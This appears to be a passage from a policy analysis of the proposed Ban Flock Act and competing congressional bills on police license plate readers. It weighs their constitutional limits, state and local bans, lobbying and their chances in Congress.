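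Cameras may be worth more to a city than they cost. Suppose a city has 1,000 car thefts a year and its cameras prevent 11% of them, which is probably a high estimate. At $10,000 a car, they would save owners $1.1 million a year. The city might also value the cases they help detectives solve, and could reasonably choose the cameras over a small grant, but it would be very unlikely to choose them over $12 million in rent subsidies.

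Some federal money reaches a city through other government bodies. For example, about $75 million in federal funding for Tempe's streetcar went to Valley Metro, the regional transit agency. It would depend on the bill's wording whether a regional agency could lose its grants because of a city's police cameras.

Earlier funding conditions have had mixed results. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold a small share of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. In 2006 it threatened to withhold 10% of the main federal justice grant from states that didn't adopt national standards for sex offender registries. Most states still fell short more than fifteen years later, partly because compliance could cost more than the penalty. Banning plate readers would cost a government very little, so the drinking-age condition is the closer comparison.

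Much would still depend on enforcement. Federal agencies would have to know which of the nearly 39,000 local governments prohibit the readers. They would presumably ask grant applicants to certify that they have a ban, and an administration that wanted police to keep the cameras might not check those certifications. The right to sue could help if it let a state attorney general challenge a grant that an agency should have withheld, but it is unclear from published accounts of the bill whether it would.

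### The constitutional limits

Congress can't order a state to pass a law, but it can offer money on condition that the state passes one. The Supreme Court set out the main limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when it upheld the drinking age law. A condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the federal interest in the program that provides the money, and not require anything unconstitutional. The Court added that a financial incentive could be large enough to amount to compulsion.

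If the bill's text is as ambiguous as the published accounts of it, a town with neither cameras nor a ban could argue that it never knowingly accepted the funding condition.

The five departments that Ludwig names differ in how closely their money relates to plate readers.

| Department | Examples of its money | Connection to plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Police grants | Strong, since some grants can pay for readers |
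| Homeland Security | Security grants, disaster aid | Strong for security grants, weak for disaster aid |
| Transportation | Roads, buses, trains | Fairly strong for roads, weaker for transit |
| Housing and Urban Development | Rent subsidies, community development | Weak |
| Health and Human Services | Medicaid, child care | Weak |

The sponsors could argue that the cameras show who visits a clinic or lives in a shelter, so even the last two departments have an interest in restricting them. That might be enough, because in *Dole* the Court accepted a fairly loose connection between highways and the drinking age, and it has never struck down a condition solely for lack of a connection.

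The amount of money is a more serious problem. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found it unconstitutional to threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". He noted that South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget in *Dole*, while the Medicaid money at stake was more than 10% of an average state's budget.

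The Ban Flock Act repeats that mistake if its "financial assistance" includes Medicaid. The term probably does cover Medicaid unless the bill excludes it, because federal civil rights law already treats Medicaid as financial assistance. A state whose police used plate readers could then lose its Medicaid funding, and a court would very likely find that coercive. The Court's test was whether states had a real choice, and a threat that large would leave them none. That would be true even though, as the sponsors could argue, switching off some cameras is a much smaller demand than running the larger program that the Medicaid expansion required.

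Removing Medicaid would help but might not be enough. Roberts was also suspicious of threats to cut off one program's money to force a change in another, which is how the bill would use housing grants. But a court could strike down just the excessive part, as the justices did in 2012 when they stopped the government from taking away existing Medicaid money and left the expansion in place for states that wanted it. A similar ruling here could leave the condition on police grants intact, and the ban on federal use would probably survive too.

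These cases mainly protect states, but cities have used them too. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked an executive order by President Trump that threatened the grants of "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement, partly because he found it coercive. Congress has more power over spending than a president acting alone, so that ruling is only a rough guide. But many Democratic cities have argued in court that the federal government shouldn't use unrelated grants to control their police, and the Ban Flock Act would do much the same thing for a different purpose.

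The sponsors could reduce the legal risk by copying the drinking age law. Withholding 5% of highway and police grants would be much easier to defend and might still persuade most states.

Congress could also regulate the data directly. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that restricts the release of drivers' personal information from state motor vehicle records. The law regulated states as owners of databases, along with private companies that obtained the information, without requiring states to regulate anyone else. A federal limit on who may store or share plate sightings could work similarly. It would also cover shopping centers and wealthy suburbs, which the funding condition would largely not affect.

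### What towns and states are doing without the bill

Tempe and Cave Creek dropped their cameras without any threat to their grants, and about 20 places dropped, suspended or turned down Flock in August 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly 30 years for all of the roughly 7,000 agencies that lease the cameras to drop them. The pace could rise, but it could also slow if the easiest cancellations come first.

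Some of the decisions were close. The council in Bandera, Texas, voted 3 to 2 to end its contract after public opposition and repeated vandalism of the town's eight cameras, according to *City Lawmaker Responds To Flock Camera Ban By Demanding A Cell*. Councilmember Jeff Flowers, who supported Flock, responded that people who wanted privacy should have the council ban technology in general. He had a point that phones reveal more than plate readers, but police usually need a warrant to get someone's phone location history, and most courts haven't required one for plate records.

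States can act faster than towns, though their first steps have been limited. On August 28, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, according to the EFF's Deeplinks blog post *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026). At the time, the Texas Tribune was about to reveal that a state agency had put at least $30 million into a surveillance network. By the EFF's description, Abbott's order leaves cities free to spend their own money. If it applies only to Flock, state agencies could also buy from a competitor.

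Three days later, Florida's transportation department banned license plate readers from state roads at the request of Governor Ron DeSantis, who had called their use "out of control". Engadget's *Flock cameras are officially banned on state roads in Florida* says the order doesn't affect the 98% of Florida's readers that are on local roads and private property. The sheriffs in Jacksonville and Okaloosa County also committed to removing theirs. Claims Journal's *Florida Bans Flock Cameras, License Plate Readers From State Roads* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade County announced it would shut down its system. The order therefore had some influence beyond the cameras it covered, but most local agencies could keep theirs.

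Abbott and DeSantis are both conservative Republicans, so concern about the cameras extends beyond the bill's sponsors. In the race to succeed DeSantis, the Republican Byron Donalds praised the order, while the Democrat David Jolly wanted the legislature to restrict the cameras.

The main weakness of the local campaign is that cities can replace Flock with another vendor, as Denver did when it switched to Axon. Smalley reports that privacy activists have long worried that anger at Flock lets competitors with very similar practices escape notice. In Tustin, California, only eight of the city's 102 readers come from Flock, according to Piedmont Exedra's *‘Don’t Flock me’*. Canceling the Flock contract would leave Tustin with 94 readers, which it would also have to give up to satisfy the Ban Flock Act.

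### The rival bills

The Atlanta Focal counted at least nine proposals pending or expected in Congress on November 10. They differ most in how they would affect a town that pays for its own cameras.

| Proposal | Scope | Effect on a town that pays for its own cameras | Reported exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Act (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Merkley) | Federal use of readers and their data; grants from at least five departments | Must give up the cameras or the grants | Tolls; uses Congress later authorizes | Released October 2 |
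| Highway amendment (Perry, García) | Recipients of federal highway money | Must give up the cameras if it receives that money | Tolls | Rejected in committee May 21 |
| H.R. 9800 (Burchett) | Federal use; federal money for cameras | Keeps the cameras | None | Introduced July 21 |
| H.R. 10221, the Flock-Off Act (Massie, Burlison) | Federal money for cameras and data | Keeps the cameras | Tolls; some border cameras | Introduced September 2 |
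| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | Police searches, retention and data sales, for all vendors | Keeps the cameras under new rules | None | Announced September 30 |

The highway amendment is the closest of these to the Ban Flock Act's funding condition. Its single sentence said that a recipient of federal highway assistance "may not use automated license plate readers for any purpose other than tolling", according to WIRED's *A Bipartisan Amendment Would End Police License Plate Tracking Nationwide*. The highway program supports about a quarter of the country's public road mileage, so the amendment could have affected many governments.

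The amendment's one sentence left open whether a city's police would count as part of the "recipient", and what the penalty would be. The first question matters because most highway money goes first to state transportation departments, which don't generally run police cameras. Because the amendment referred to use, a town without cameras would have had nothing to do. That was simpler than the Ban Flock Act, which appears to require a prohibition.

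The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee rejected the amendment even though more than 40 civil society groups had supported it. In *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026), the advocacy group Demand Progress blamed Representative Rick Larsen, a Democrat from the liberal state of Washington, for a "key vote" against it. Some members might vote differently now, after the summer's revelations about police stalking, but the committee's vote is the only direct test so far of this kind of funding condition.

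A bill from Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would do much of what the federal half of the Ban Flock Act is meant to do. It would stop federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing automated surveillance systems that can identify or track people, including plate readers. If an agency broke the rule, it would have to delete the data within 30 days and couldn't use it in court, the Congressional Research Service reports. Published accounts of the Ban Flock Act mention no such rule on evidence, so Burchett's bill appears stricter in that respect.

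Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, has proposed a more flexible bill, the FLAFO Act, announced in *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless ‘Flock Safety’ Surveillance*. It would generally require federal agencies to get a warrant for records from networked readers. The Atlanta Focal reports exceptions for some defense and security agencies, emergencies such as terrorism, and missing people. Under Steube's bill, the FBI could ask local police about a kidnapper's car, which the Ban Flock Act might forbid.

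H.R. 9716, the House bill that would require a warrant for federal access to local camera data, appears to come from Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican. The Office of Rep. Keith Self (2026) announced a matching bill in July.

Common Dreams' *Tlaib Unveils Bill to Ban Federal Funding for Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, announced a bill on October 14 to ban federal funding for surveillance systems that include plate readers. A few proposals would instead support the use of plate readers. H.R. 9199, for example, would require Customs and Border Protection to upgrade its readers at ports of entry.

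### What the Flock-Off Act would really do

Massie has described his bill in two different ways. In the press release from Representative Burlison's office, he says it "withholds federal money from municipalities and police departments that deploy Flock cameras", which sounds like the Ban Flock Act. But he told Spectrum News that the bill "doesn't ban Flock cameras" and only stops the federal government from paying for them, according to Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*.

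The draft text supports the second description. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Flock-Off Act* (2026), a city would have 180 days to stop operating cameras it had run with federal money, or lose further money from the program that paid for them. If it then spent federal money on cameras again, the granting agency would withhold further payments under that program until the city repaid the money. A city that paid for its cameras with local taxes would lose no funding.

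The draft also tries to stop cities from using federal grants to free up their own money for cameras. It would forbid using federal funds to "subsidize" or "offset" spending on cameras, even indirectly. If a police department used a grant for patrol cars and spent the savings on plate readers, an auditor could argue that the grant had offset the cost of the readers. But the auditor would struggle to prove it, because the department could say it had planned to buy both.

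Federal agencies would face something close to a ban, because all their money is federal. The draft covers data-sharing agreements and subscriptions as well as cameras. It may not stop an ICE agent from phoning a state trooper to ask for a sighting if the two agencies had no agreement and no money changed hands. The Ban Flock Act's ban on using the data would cover that call.

The Republican bill, whose effect on traffic enforcement King wrote about in late October, has also alarmed supporters of speed and red-light cameras. In *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?* (2026), Fitzgerald reports fears that it would effectively ban automated traffic enforcement nationwide, because it covers devices that automatically record motor vehicles.

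Those fears are partly justified. The draft covers devices that use automated image processing to extract a plate number or other vehicle information, convert it into computer-readable data and send it to a remote system. Many modern speed cameras probably do all of that. The draft has exceptions for tolls and the border but none for traffic safety.

Even so, the bill would cut off only federal money for these cameras. A city that pays for its speed cameras with local money or fines could keep them and its other grants. If the Ban Flock Act's definition is similarly broad, that act would threaten traffic cameras more, because a city could lose unrelated grants for using them.

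Losing speed and red-light cameras could make roads less safe. Fitzgerald writes that excessive speeding fell 84% where San Francisco installed speed cameras, and that red-light cameras reduce crashes with injuries by 20%. Khanna, who cosponsored Massie's bill, told her, "I'm for speed and red light cameras", and said police don't abuse them as they do Flock's. An explicit exception for speed and red-light cameras would make the bill match his view.

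The two kinds of camera are harder to separate than Khanna suggests, however. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that a Georgia State Patrol officer used a Flock reader in December 2025 to ticket a motorcyclist for holding a phone. An exception for traffic enforcement would therefore have to depend on how police use a camera and its data. Otherwise, they could keep a plate reader network by also using it to write tickets. Massie's exception for tolls already depends on use, since it applies only if toll collectors use the data for nothing else.

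### Lobbying and public opinion

Flock spent $430,000 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, a modest sum next to the millions that the largest technology companies spend each quarter. It hired two more lobbying firms in August, which suggests that it takes the bills seriously. Motorola Solutions and Axon also lobby the federal government, but they sell radios, body cameras and much else to police, so their total spending is a poor measure of how hard they are lobbying for plate readers.

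Flock opposes even Massie's limit on federal money. It told Spectrum News that withholding the money would harm public safety and that Congress should pass safeguards "rather than banning a critical public safety tool". As Massie said, his bill wouldn't ban the cameras, but Flock would lose some sales if police had to buy them without federal money.

Police may be more influential than the company, because every member of Congress has local departments that can describe a case the cameras helped solve. They might respond as police have in California, where at least 39 police agencies and officers' unions oppose Senate Bill 1013, a state bill on the readers. Piedmont Exedra reports that those groups have spent at least $5.6 million combined on legislative campaigns since 2000. That averages only about $5,500 a year for each group, and they care about many other issues. Their cases may persuade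 legislators more than their money does. Tustin's police chief, for example, said the city's readers helped detectives quickly rule out a murdered woman's ex-husband as a suspect and catch someone else.

Public opinion moved against the cameras by a net 20 percentage points in YouGov's polling between 2025 and late August 2026. But YouGov didn't ask in those polls whether a city should lose housing money for having the cameras, and some people who dislike them would surely say no. Opinion could also shift back after a well-publicized kidnapping that police solved with a plate reader, or one they failed to solve after their city had removed its readers.

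### Prospects after the midterms

Smalley reported in October that observers thought legislation on the cameras had a real chance, but it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for it after the elections. Even the Flock-Off Act, which has a bill number and seven sponsors, was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Flock-Off Act*. With about a month left before the current Congress ends, the Ban Flock Act is very unlikely to pass this year, and its sponsors will have to start again in January 2027.

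They will then have a friendlier Congress, because Democrats won both houses in November. Democratic committee chairs could give the bill a hearing and a vote, which Republican leaders had little reason to do. Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee that investigated Flock, though he can still introduce his bill and work with Democrats on it.

Democratic control doesn't guarantee support for the funding condition. Larsen, who would be in line to chair the House transportation committee if he remains its senior Democrat, voted against a much narrower condition in May. Democrats who represent large cities would also have to risk their constituents' transit and housing money to pressure police departments that might not give in.

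Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the sponsors would almost certainly need Republicans. Steube has called the cameras "one of the very few things that Bernie Sanders and I agree upon". But the Republican bills mostly restrict federal agencies or federal spending on cameras. None of those described here would take away unrelated grants from a town that pays for its own cameras, though Perry's amendment came closest. A Republican who wants the federal government to do less could easily support a limit on the FBI and still object to telling Tustin how to run its police.

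President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He would have strong reasons to reject a ban on federal use, because his administration relies on local police to help enforce immigration law and the FBI has planned to buy nationwide access to plate readers. Even the milder warrant bills would hinder his immigration policy, though he would find it politically harder to veto a bill that conservative Republicans had written.

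Congress could also attach a limit to a larger bill that the president wants to sign. Annual spending laws contain many provisions that forbid agencies from using money for a particular purpose. A similar provision could stop the Justice Department from paying for plate readers, or require agencies to get a warrant before spending money to search local records. It would usually last only a year, but it wouldn't need a separate Senate vote.

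Marlow of the ACLU told Smalley that Congress's critical next step is to unite around a single bill, and that only a ban would fully protect people. Those goals conflict for now. The bill most likely to unite the two parties would require federal agencies to get warrants, and perhaps end federal grants for cameras. That would make it harder for ICE to use local records, but it wouldn't stop a local officer from looking up an ex-wife.

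The full Ban Flock Act probably can't become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or the backlash grows enough to produce a two-thirds majority in both houses. Until then, states are more likely than Congress to decide whether local police keep their cameras. A state legislature can ban every police department in the state from using them without threatening to withhold grants.
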